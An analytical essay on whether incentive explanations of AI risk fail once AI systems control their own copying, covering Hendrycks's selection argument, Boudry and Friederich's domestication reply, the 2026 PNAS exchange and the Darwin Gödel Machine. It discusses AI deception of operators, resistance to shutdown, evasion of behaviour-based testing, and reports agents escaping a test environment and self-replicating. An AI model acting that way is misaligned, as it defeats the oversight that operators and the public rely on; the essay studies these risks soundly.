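# Do incentive explanations of AI risk fail once AI systems control their own copying?

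## What an incentive restatement is and when it is said to expire

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect natural selection to act on AI systems much as it acts on organisms, favouring selfish systems that spread to the detriment of humans. Critics answer that this is economics described in biological terms. They argue that people build AI systems, copy them and pay for the computers they run on, so whatever spreads does so because somebody profits from it. This answer assumes that people will keep making those decisions, and it would be weaker if AI systems earned money, copied themselves, trained their own successors or recruited human supporters.

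A current AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a training process has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it exactly, and each duplicate running on a computer is a copy of the model. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or perhaps a bank account, so it can carry out a task over many steps. Two agents with the same weights can still behave differently because their owners give them different instructions and permissions. Propagation here means building, copying and running an AI system, and keeping it in service. Keeping a system in service matters as much as copying it, because a system also persists when nobody switches it off.

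### Natural selection without biology

The evolutionary argument needs a definition of natural selection that doesn't depend on genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave one in *The Units of Selection* (1970), where he reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations, so fitness is heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea.

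The Price equation, a standard formula for how a trait changes in a population, expresses the same logic:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait value of individual $i$, $w_i$ is the number of copies it leaves, $\bar{w}$ is the average number of copies, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the population's average trait. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term corrects for inexact copying. For example, suppose five of ten agents cut corners ($z = 1$) and five do not ($z = 0$). Next year there are three copies of each corner-cutter and one of each careful agent. The average number of copies is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the share of corner-cutters rises by $0.5/2 = 0.25$, from a half to three quarters.

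The share would be three quarters whether a purchasing manager ordered the copies or a program outside human control made them itself. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that Lewontin's conditions leave open what makes some variants reproduce more than others, and they build much of their case on this gap. Natural selection in this minimal sense can occur with or without a human chooser.

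### From competition to selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made the best-known case that these conditions are dangerous. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions. There are many of them and they differ; developers base new versions on old ones; some versions spread further than others.
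2. Firms and states compete, so they hand more and more work to AI agents that do it cheaply. After months without an error, checking looks like waste and they stop. Those that hold back lose ground.
3. Agents under looser constraints do better. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an agent that must never break it, and some extra ones. Deceiving people, gathering resources and being awkward to switch off also help an agent stay in use.
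4. Firms adopt and imitate whatever works, so these traits become more common.
5. Agents with these traits weaken human control further and in time help to build the next generation. Human intentions then count for little, and the designs that propagate best fill the population.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that helps propagate an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends anything. An AI system that automates a job and leaves a person unemployed can count as selfish in this sense. He labels his scenario hypothetical and thinks unprecedented coordination between firms and between nations could remove the competition that drives it.

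Boudry, a critic of Hendrycks's argument, accepts its first step. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a popular summary of his paper with Friederich, he grants that AI models vary, descend from one another and succeed or fail in the market. For most of Hendrycks's argument, humans make the choices: they delegate, relax the checks and imitate rivals' designs. AI agents begin to shape their successors only near the end. Up to that point, a reader could remove every mention of evolution and still have a recognisable story about competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, contains both versions. It describes a pattern of automation and then goes on to "re-frame" it as the result of evolutionary dynamics.

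### Rewording one step

An incentive restatement rewords a claim about selection among AI systems as a claim about what benefits the humans or firms who choose among those systems. For example, "selection favours deceptive agents" becomes "firms profit from agents that deceive customers or regulators, so firms deploy them".

Hendrycks's own examples are easy to restate in terms of incentives. He observes that a business able to deceive regulators without getting caught has an edge over one that refuses fraud on principle, and he cites Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests. Volkswagen's desire to pass the tests and sell its cars explains the software without any appeal to natural selection.

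In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry makes the reply most bluntly. Boudry concedes that people may well select AI systems for addictive content or for attacking others, but argues that those people are then breeding the systems for traits they value, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. The harm "derives from human intentions like profit-making, not from blind evolution", where blind evolution means selection that no agent with foresight directs. Boudry considers it redundant and misleading to call such systems selfish, like saying that poodle genes manipulate the human taste for fluffiness.

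The rewording keeps much of the original meaning. Both sentences imply that deceptive agents will become more common because they succeed in a competitive market. The incentive version is better in one respect, because it identifies someone who could be fined.

The restatement leaves out two things, though. The first is the possibility that the firm itself is deceived. In the restatement, the victims are customers and regulators, and the firm is complicit. But Hendrycks also describes agents that hide their dangerous tendencies from their own operators. Most agents in a large population may be unable to do this, but operators are less likely to switch off the few that can, because they see no danger in them, and so the trait spreads. The firm does not profit from being fooled and would pay to stop it. The restatement could be changed to "firms keep the agents that seem to profit them", which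 is true, but the explanation would then depend on what the firm can detect as well as what it gains. Boudry and Friederich doubt that agents would often fool their operators this way, because an agent with selfish motives to conceal must have acquired them somewhere, and developers would have to miss the problem over many generations.

The restatement also leaves out inheritance. "Firms profit, so firms deploy" explains a purchase, but Hendrycks's claim is about a population whose later members inherit traits from earlier ones, which can include traits nobody paid for. In his example, an AI system helps people build AI systems that perform better but are also harder to interpret. Firms pay for the performance and get the opacity with it. If the next generation inherits both and the process repeats, the population can become much more opaque. Incentives still explain each adoption, but explaining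 where the population ends up also requires an account of what each version passes to the next.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection that all this is human choice. In an appendix, he declines to separate artificial from natural selection because people nominally in control often have to do what competition demands. He writes that selecting an AI system for competitiveness "is easily interpreted as natural selection", and on that view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. But this restates incentives as selection, and it concedes more than he seems to want, because competitive pressure consists of payoffs and a manager under that pressure still responds to them. Incentives can also explain results that nobody wants. Hendrycks gives the example of fishers who exhaust a stock they would all like to preserve, which economists have long explained by what each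 fisher stands to gain from the next catch.

### The same quarrel about firms

Economists had this argument in the 1950s. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed an economics that did not need to assume that firms maximise profit or predict the future. He treated the economy as an "adoptive mechanism". Plants grow towards the sunny side of a building without any motive, because the leaves that happen to catch more light grow faster. In the same way, firms that happen to make money survive, whatever their managers intended. In Alchian's analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

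Edith Penrose, an economist later known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked this reasoning in 1952 in the *American Economic Review*. *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, a historical study by Levallois, sets out her case. Penrose argued that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common. The most important feature of firms is that people run them on purpose, and organisms lack it. Attributing the growth of firms to laws of nature, she wrote, "diverts attention from the importance of human decisions and motives" and makes that growth seem inevitable. Treating innovation as somebody's attempt to do something begins to explain it, while calling it a chance mutation does not.

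Three years later she offered a replacement. She kept the idea that firms have a built-in tendency to grow, but made their growth depend on human motivation, usually the businessman's search for profit. That is an incentive restatement, though she didn't call it one. She also had a political reason for wanting one. In her 1952 article she quoted John D. Rockefeller's remark that a large business grows by "survival of the fittest", and she saw that such language excused men like him. The same worry applies to AI, because a company whose agent has defrauded its customers might want to blame evolution.

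Late in life Penrose softened her position, telling the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she no longer took human deliberation as given. In any case, her original objection rested on the fact that only humans could make a firm's decisions, which no one had reason to question in 1952. The objection applies to AI only to the extent that this is still true.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen put a related complaint to Hendrycks in April 2023, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He observed that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models, and asked why a paper with such alarming conclusions did not contain one. He requested a model with two assumptions built in.

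The first is that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, arrangements in which one party rewards another by results because it cannot fully observe the work. If an AI system is indifferent to risk, such a contract might get the best possible result out of it. If it dislikes risk it will shirk somewhat, and if it shirks altogether people may stop investing in it, which, as Cowen noted, brings selection back in. (All this supposes that the AI system wants something that a human can pay it with.)

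Cowen allowed that some buyers might choose ruthless AI systems, but he doubted that most would, since few people try to hire ruthless employees. He called the balance between the two the main question. He also put a time limit on both of his assumptions, saying that people will select for what pleases them "at least for a while" and that contracts will work for "some while into the evolutionary process".

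Cowen's first assumption would not settle the dispute even while it held. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that help an AI system spread, and he expects training on human approval to encourage flattery. A model in which people copy what pleases them could therefore produce either Cowen's agreeable assistants or Hendrycks's deceivers, depending on how well people can tell them apart. Cowen was right that Hendrycks had not modelled this.

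### Two conditions and a test

An incentive restatement succeeds only if humans make the decisions that determine propagation and the payoffs to those humans explain which variants spread. A possible test of the two conditions together is whether changing human payoffs would change which variants spread.

Deceiving regulators passes the test. One of Hendrycks's loose constraints lets an agent risk getting caught "if the fines do not exceed the profits". Suppose, with invented figures, that deception earns a firm 10 million dollars a year and that regulators catch it one year in five. With a fine of $F$ million, the expected gain is $10 - 0.2F$ million a year, which is a gain of 4 million if the fine is 30 million and a loss of 2 million if it is 60 million. When the fine is above 50 million, firms that can do this calculation retire the agent, and the others lose money on it until they close.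 Alchian would have been content with either route. The test is more lenient than Penrose, who would have wanted to know what the managers were thinking.

The result is less clear when an agent deceives its own firm. If being deceived costs the firm more, it has a stronger incentive to find the deceptive agent but no more information about which one to remove. The mix of variants changes only to the extent that extra spending improves inspection. Humans still make every decision in this case, but their payoffs explain only part of the outcome.

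Human payoffs can also matter when humans don't control copying. Suppose AI systems copy themselves onto other people's computers, and a government pays a bounty for each copy destroyed. A larger bounty would change which variants survive, even though no human decided to make any of the copies. A positive result on the test therefore doesn't show that humans control propagation, and the first condition needs to be checked separately.

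The restatement's defenders say it expires when that first condition fails. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the Quillette version of his essay, Boudry wrote that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." His reassurance holds as long as humans control AI's reproduction, as breeders do with domesticated animals. It lapses if AI goes feral, meaning that it was built under human control but now reproduces outside it. He thinks current techniques are not close to producing feral AI, though he finds it plausible that it will eventually emerge, by accident or through malice. Hendrycks expects human control over the shaping of AI to fade "after the early stages". They disagree largely about how long humans will keep doing the selecting and how much human preferences count under competition.

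But humans need not lose control of AI reproduction all at once. An AI system might pay its own running costs while a person still decides whether to copy it, or choose its successor while a company still pays the electricity bill. Humans might also make every formal decision but rely on information that an AI system supplies. How much of the incentive restatement still holds when humans no longer make the decisions that determine what spreads, or when they still make them but their payoffs no longer explain what spreads?

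## How human control of copying supports incentive explanations

The incentive restatement is strongest while people decide on every copy of every AI system, and Boudry and Friederich explain why most fully. They agree with Hendrycks that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But those conditions imply very little about which traits will spread. A kennel meets them whether its gentlest or its fiercest dogs leave the most puppies. To predict that AI will turn out selfish, one needs a further premise about what does the selecting, and in AI development people do it.

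The Price equation gives the same result with numbers. In the earlier example, corner-cutters rose from half of the agents to three quarters. Now suppose corner-cutting has cost the buyers money, so they order three copies of each careful agent and one of each corner-cutter. The covariance changes from 0.5 to −0.5, and the share of corner-cutters falls to a quarter. The only difference between the two cases is which agents the buyers want, since variation and inheritance are the same in both.

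Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a semantic shift. To argue that natural selection acts on AI, he uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers breeding. But he then argues that the results will be selfish based on what evolution has produced in the wild, where nobody chose which animals reproduced. An instinct to survive and gather resources helps almost any wild animal leave descendants. By contrast, people usually kill a dog that attacks them, or at least don't breed it. Boudry and Friederich accept that selection occurs whether it is natural or artificial, but they think the difference determines which traits result.

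### Breeding with and without a plan

Darwin did not draw a sharp line between breeding and the wild. Breeders understood selection well before he wrote about it, according to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026). Sheep breeders in Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic, had a German term for artificial selection by 1812. Darwin's contribution was to divide artificial selection into two kinds. In methodical selection, a breeder chooses parents to reach a goal. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best, and the breed changes over the generations without anyone intending it.

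Unconscious selection also preserves traits nobody is looking for if they come with traits people like. For this reason, Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues suggest that it may have changed domestic breeds more than methodical selection did. They read Darwin as placing methodical, unconscious and natural selection on a continuum. But Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, thought that evidence from domestic animals should not be used to argue about how new species arise.

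Much of the AI market looks like unconscious selection. Subscribers who switch chatbots and office managers who renew licences aren't trying to shape the next model. Boudry and Friederich would still call this domestication, since people make the decisions. The restatement also still holds, but it explains less than it does for methodical selection, because customers' preferences explain only why a chatbot stayed in service, not the other traits that came with it.

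Boudry and Friederich also use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree and places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether reproduction is limited to specialised cells (as in animals), whether small changes in design make small changes in success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations that score well are paradigm cases. Marginal cases include most computer viruses, which copy themselves at different rates but never mutate, and empires, which grow or shrink without any clear moment of birth.

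AI development differs somewhat from typical biological evolution. Cells copy DNA with roughly one error in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair reduce this to at most one in ten billion per generation. The remaining errors supply the variation that evolution needs. Copying a weights file exactly adds no variation, so new variants come mostly from engineers, who can redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution takes small steps. AI developers also borrow ideas from rival firms, so their systems don't form the cleanly branching family tree found in most animals, whose traits pass from parent to offspring.

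Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct variation by designing new versions, or selection by deciding which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider control over selection more consequential. Some crop breeders, for example, bombard plants with ionising radiation to cause random mutations and then keep the few plants they want. The mutations are as undirected as any in nature, but the farmer still gets a better crop.

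The other dimensions support their argument less, because a population further from the Darwinian paradigm isn't necessarily safer. Bacteria pass genes to one another, not only to their offspring, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. In an article that Stuff republished, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks observed that organisms that acquire genes this way needn't wait for the right mutation, and that AI systems might do something similar with code. A population can be less Darwinian than a herd of deer in this respect and still change much faster. Any reassurance therefore has to rest on the direction of selection alone.

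### How a trait gets copied when people decide

Biologists most often identify domestication by whether people decide which individuals breed, which is a matter of degree. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard because most roam and pick their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI firmly domesticated. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild and making slightly varied copies of itself.

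The criterion implies a particular causal structure. When people control copying, a trait can affect the number of copies only along this path:

$$\text{trait} \rightarrow \text{what people observe} \rightarrow \text{their decision} \rightarrow \text{number of copies}$$

When humans control copying, their payoffs influence which agents they decide to copy, and an agent's traits affect its number of copies only through that decision. Two agents may differ in how much they would resist a shutdown, but if the buyer treats them alike, they leave the same number of copies. When an AI system is feral, its traits also affect the number of copies directly. An agent that is good at finding unguarded servers will then have more copies than one that isn't, regardless of what anyone decides.

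This is why Boudry and Friederich find little use for the language of selfish replicators, which the biologist Richard Dawkins made popular. A replicator is anything that persists through copying, such as a gene, and biologists find it useful to ask what would benefit a gene as if it had interests. One can also talk this way about domestic animals, such as Boudry's example of the poodle, but he and Friederich consider this unnecessary, though not strictly wrong, because the breeder's taste already explains the animal's traits. They think replicator language explains most when no intentional agent is selecting.

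They make an exception for culture. Dawkins used "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, and Boudry and Friederich consider a meme's point of view very useful for understanding superstitions, fads and catchy tunes. People do all of this copying, but they do it without reflection; nobody weighs the merits of a tune before humming it. So on Boudry and Friederich's account, a human must choose what to copy as well as make each copy, in the sense that what the person wants explains what the person passes on. This corresponds to the second condition for a restatement, that human payoffs explain which variants spread. People who install or share an AI system out of habit would satisfy the first condition and might fail the second.

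The restatement relies on people choosing among AI systems, and it would not hold if those systems merely depended on people. This distinction matters for the opposing objection that human involvement hardly matters. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel argues that AI's dependence on developers and hardware doesn't exempt it from natural selection, because replicators need not build their own vehicles. Parasites, for example, spread in bodies that other genes built. That is correct about natural selection in the minimal sense, and Boudry and Friederich would agree. But people compare AI systems and keep the ones they prefer, which hosts don't do with parasites.

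### Domesticated and dangerous

Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, as Boudry and Friederich warn. Breeders have selected some dogs for aggression, including pit bull terriers and the American Bully XL, and these dogs sometimes endanger their owners. If an army builds AI systems to strike an enemy and keeps the most lethal versions, those systems are very dangerous, but they are still domesticated in the technical sense because people control which versions the army builds and keeps.

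A weapons programme of this kind strongly supports the incentive restatement, because people make every decision about copying and what they want explains the result. "Selection favours lethal AI" adds nothing to "armies pay for lethal AI". The restatement identifies who is responsible for a harm, but it doesn't imply that the harm will be small.

Boudry and Friederich expect markets to restrain many of these harms. They point to aviation, where airlines compete partly on their safety records and an accident can ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards. In both industries, regulators, customers and courts made it expensive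 for companies to operate unsafely.

The comparison with aviation is only moderately reassuring. Passengers have every reason to care about an airline's safety because they are on board when it crashes, but the buyer of an AI system that deceives other people may never be harmed by it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't concentrate on a short list of known failures, as they do with reactors, and engineers understand trained models far less well than aircraft. They reply that neither difference makes selection blind. If anything, a system with many uses faces many testers with many demands. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI will acquire a survival instinct, but it doesn't settle whether AI will be safe, and they don't claim that it does.

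Boudry and Friederich quote a military project imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, which falls between breeding and evolution in the wild. Millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of a robot factory, and the winners program the factory to make more of their kind. The generals who built the park want the ultimate soldier, but they do not pick the winners. Their goal explains why the park exists, but inside it a robot's traits directly determine how many copies it leaves, so any trait that helps robots win fights or capture the factory will spread, whether or not the generals would have asked for it. Boudry and Friederich count the park as properly Darwinian, and they are right by the causal criterion, because humans set up the selection process but do not control reproduction within it.

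### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels challenged the domestication argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They wrote about evolvable AI, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry replied with a letter to the journal, the three answered him in July, and he responded again on his blog.

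Boudry equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with blind selection. The three authors' example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Parasites evolve among the programs without anyone directing them, followed by parasites of the parasites, but all of them remain confined to one machine. The two sides disagree about whether some current research methods are moving gradually from breeding towards an ecosystem, particularly the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself and keeps versions that score well on coding tests. They agree that the distinction matters, and Brooks reports that Müller and his co-authors accept that breeder-like control would make catastrophe less likely.

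#### Many people choosing

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, when the spread of AI models "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then copy and alter cheaply. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread.

Boudry answers that many people separately choosing AI systems resembles husbandry as people have usually practised it. Thousands of farmers and owners shaped medieval crops and dog breeds through their own choices, often without a plan. He adds that a variety of choosers should make AI systems less likely to all evolve towards the same selfish type, since dogs have evolved into many different breeds.

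Boudry is right on the immediate question. Even when ten thousand people choose what to copy, what each of them wants still explains what each of them copies. Both conditions still hold despite the objection, but the explanation is harder to use because there is no longer one firm whose payoffs a regulator could change.

His point about variety is weaker because it concerns the typical AI system, and a single unusual one could begin the end of human control. Suppose that 10,000 groups hold the weights of a capable model, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a version that copies itself. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one does so within a year is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how a small risk per group can become a large overall risk, which explains the PNAS paper's case for central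 control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a notice from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises that case by calling for control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Open weights do not make the restatement false now, but they make it more likely to become false later.

#### Choosers with bad aims

The three authors also argue that selection happens at several stages, so selfish traits could return later even if a firm first selects for docility. Online platforms may then select for whatever holds users' attention or gets past content filters, criminals for skill at attack, and markets for whoever releases first. Boudry replies that these people are breeding AI for traits they value. This is the plainest form of the incentive restatement, and it succeeds here, because a spammer who keeps the model that best evades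 a filter is choosing it for money. The objection shows that human incentives can be harmful, which nobody in the debate denies.

The same paper raises a question that is harder to dismiss: who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating compound? Boudry treats this as a familiar worry about addiction. That seems right for sugar beet, because the plant influenced people only by being sweet. It would be less clear for a product that could change what a particular buyer wants.

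### Breeding for ability and judging by behaviour

The strongest objection in the PNAS paper is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. Farmers selected animals for traits such as the taste of their milk or the colour of their coats, which did not affect their control of the herd. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding have made domestic animals easier to control, but selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape control.

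Boudry denies that ability brings a desire for control. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the computers now easily beat every grandmaster, but they are no harder to switch off than before. In his view, a drive to dominate has to come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let $c$ be an AI system's capability and $k$ its controllability, meaning how easily people can correct it, stop it and decide whether to copy it. Suppose that buyers order more copies of systems that are capable and of systems that are controllable, so that system $i$ leaves $w_i = a + b c_i + e k_i$ copies. The weights $b$ and $e$ measure how much buyers reward each trait. If copies inherit both traits exactly, the Price equation implies that average controllability changes in proportion to

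$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,k) = b\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,k) + e\,\mathrm{Var}(k)$$

In Boudry's example of chess computers, capability and controllability are unrelated, so the first term is zero and controllability rises as long as buyers place any value on it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect more capable systems to be less controllable. For example, if $\mathrm{Var}(k)$ is 1 and $\mathrm{Cov}(c,k)$ is −0.5, controllability falls whenever buyers reward capability more than twice as strongly as controllability.

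Chess is a poor guide to the value of that covariance, because a chess program can only choose moves, however well it plays. An agent that writes software, uses a web browser and manages accounts has abilities that could also help it avoid correction, whether or not it has a drive to do so. The PNAS paper's argument is therefore the stronger of the two, although the size of the effect is an open question and buyers who care enough about control can outweigh it.

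In this model people still make every copy. Their payoffs determine $b$ and $e$, and a law that made uncontrollable systems expensive would raise $e$ and could reverse the trend. The restatement therefore holds, but it must add that buyers who pay for ability also lose some control. The link between the two traits is a fact about the technology, so it can't be learned from buyers' motives. Darwin's unconscious selection has the same form, but a breeder whose cows slowly turn brown still has a herd to select from. Here the unplanned trait affects whether people will keep selecting at all.

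#### Judging from the outside

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that even careful breeding can go wrong because testers will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. They call such evaluation "phenotypic", after the biological term for an organism's visible traits. It is poor at finding rare and catastrophic failures, and they think a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this problem worse.

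In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that it was normal for almost the whole history of breeding. Until very recently, dog breeders knew nothing about dogs' genes. He and Friederich had already compared opaque AI with early plant breeding, where potato varieties sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

The comparison shows that outward judgement can work, but it doesn't answer the point about rare failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000. If testers try 1,000 tasks at random, it has about a 90 per cent chance of passing without a failure ($0.9999^{1{,}000} \approx 0.90$). In a million tasks after release, it would fail about 100 times. Every copy of an AI model also has the same flaw, whereas a poisonous potato harms the people who eat from one field, and a neighbour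 may be growing another variety.

More testing helps if failures occur at random. The same system would pass a test of 30,000 tasks only about 5 per cent of the time, so a firm with more at stake could reduce its risk by testing more, and its payoffs would still help to explain which systems it keeps. Testing helps much less if the failure appears only in conditions that the testers don't reproduce. In the equation above, buyers would then reward apparent controllability, $s$, and the last term would become $e\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,k)$. When apparent and real controllability are unrelated, this term is zero however large $e$ is. People would still decide on every copy and care a great deal about controllability, but this would not make the systems they chose any more controllable.

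Judging AI systems by their outward behaviour can therefore make the second condition fail while the first still holds. How often this happens depends on how misleading that behaviour is, so the dispute about deception is relevant here.

#### Whether a model can gain by deceiving

The PNAS paper cited current models' ability to deceive, and hidden triggers that survive ordinary safety training, as evidence that people selecting AI systems can't always tell which are safe. Boudry answered that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing and continue whatever story a prompt begins, so a model given a scenario about a rogue AI writes like one. He added that AI companies retrain models that misbehave, so deception reduces a model's chances of having successors. Müller and colleagues replied that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved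 or came from training, and that systems with that leverage might acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate.

In a later response, Boudry makes the stricter claim that real deception requires something to gain. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions, but its genes become more or less common depending on whether it fools birds. According to Boudry, nothing about a deployed language model's future propagation "depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone". He therefore argues that the model only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares love only appears to feel it.

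This is hard to reconcile with his earlier reply. If companies retrain the models that they catch deceiving people, a model's influence on later versions depends on whether they catch it. Selection against visible deception leaves invisible deception in place, which is also how the moth's genes persist. Boudry could answer that a few rounds of retraining are nothing like the many generations that shaped the moth. That is true, and it is a good reason to doubt that deception in current models evolved, but it doesn't show that these models have no stake in his sense.

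He also quotes the view that an AI system without a request would sit and wait. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that AI agents built on OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents working on a long task evidently do many things that nobody requested. The incident is evidence against the view that AI systems are passive, but it is not evidence that selection produced the behaviour.

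Why an AI system misleads a buyer matters less to the restatement than the fact that it does. Whether the system misleads the buyer by accident or deceives them for gain, the buyer's interest does not explain the purchase. A deceptive AI system with a stake in being copied would make buyers' errors more systematic, because the versions that mislead people best would remain.

### Precaution and the shared concession

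The rest of the exchange is about how worried to be. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology. He blames it for extra deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power, and for blindness that a vitamin-enriched rice could have prevented. He allows, though, for a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks.

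They also disagreed about a comparison with COVID-19. The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage long shaped by selection in wild animals, while AI has been domesticated throughout its existence. The authors replied that they had meant that the routes by which new diseases reach humans were known beforehand and stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. On timing, the authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. Those experiments matter more to the restatement than the virus analogy does, because they concern how a trait directly affects the number of copies.

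In a second letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but say that regulators can't apply it without something to measure. They would assess whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist, whether it has ways of varying them, what selection pressures act on it, and what access it has to the outside world. Their list of pressures includes benchmarks and market performance alongside survival and evasion. A system could therefore raise concern on all five counts while a company still decided how many copies to run, so the assessment would also have to record who makes that decision.

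The two sides mostly agree about what would happen without such a decision-maker. Boudry and Friederich accept that if AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for many generations, they could come to resist being switched off and pose a grave danger to human societies. Their one reservation is that sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want regulation before any of this begins. Boudry thinks they exaggerate how near it is, but he endorses their proposal to ban releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

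## AI systems that design and choose their successors

A company can own every computer that an AI system runs on, pay all its costs and approve every release, yet leave most of the choosing to AI. Suppose the company wants a better coding assistant and gives its existing one a budget to build one. The assistant proposes changes to its own design, builds several hundred variants, tests and ranks them, and recommends one to train or deploy. A manager approves the recommendation. Humans still make the final decision, so an incentive restatement meets its first condition, at least formally. It is less clear that human payoffs explain which variant spreads, because a manager who sees only the top-ranked variant may have had little influence on which one came first.

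Letting AI systems propose variants is fairly safe while people still judge the results, as breeders do when they irradiate crops to produce mutations and then choose which plants to keep. Giving AI systems control of the tests and the ranking matters more, because these determine which variants survive.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a small working loop in which AI agents rewrite their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real software, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and a program around it that supplies tools and organises the work. The agents rewrite only the program.

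1. An archive starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. A formula picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few existing children, but leaves every agent some chance.
3. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts programming tasks from a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. It starts with 10 tasks that check whether it can still edit code, and faces more if it does well.
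5. An agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive. The loop discards the others.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in existing software. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% for the first agent to 50% for the best one. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained more precise editing tools, for example, and had begun to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

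Self-modification contributed to these gains. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. Progress also suffered when each agent had to build on the latest version instead of drawing on the archive, because one bad change then hampered everything after it. The improvements carried over to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used during the run, the first agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Agents can therefore pass useful traits to their successors through code alone, without changing any model's weights.

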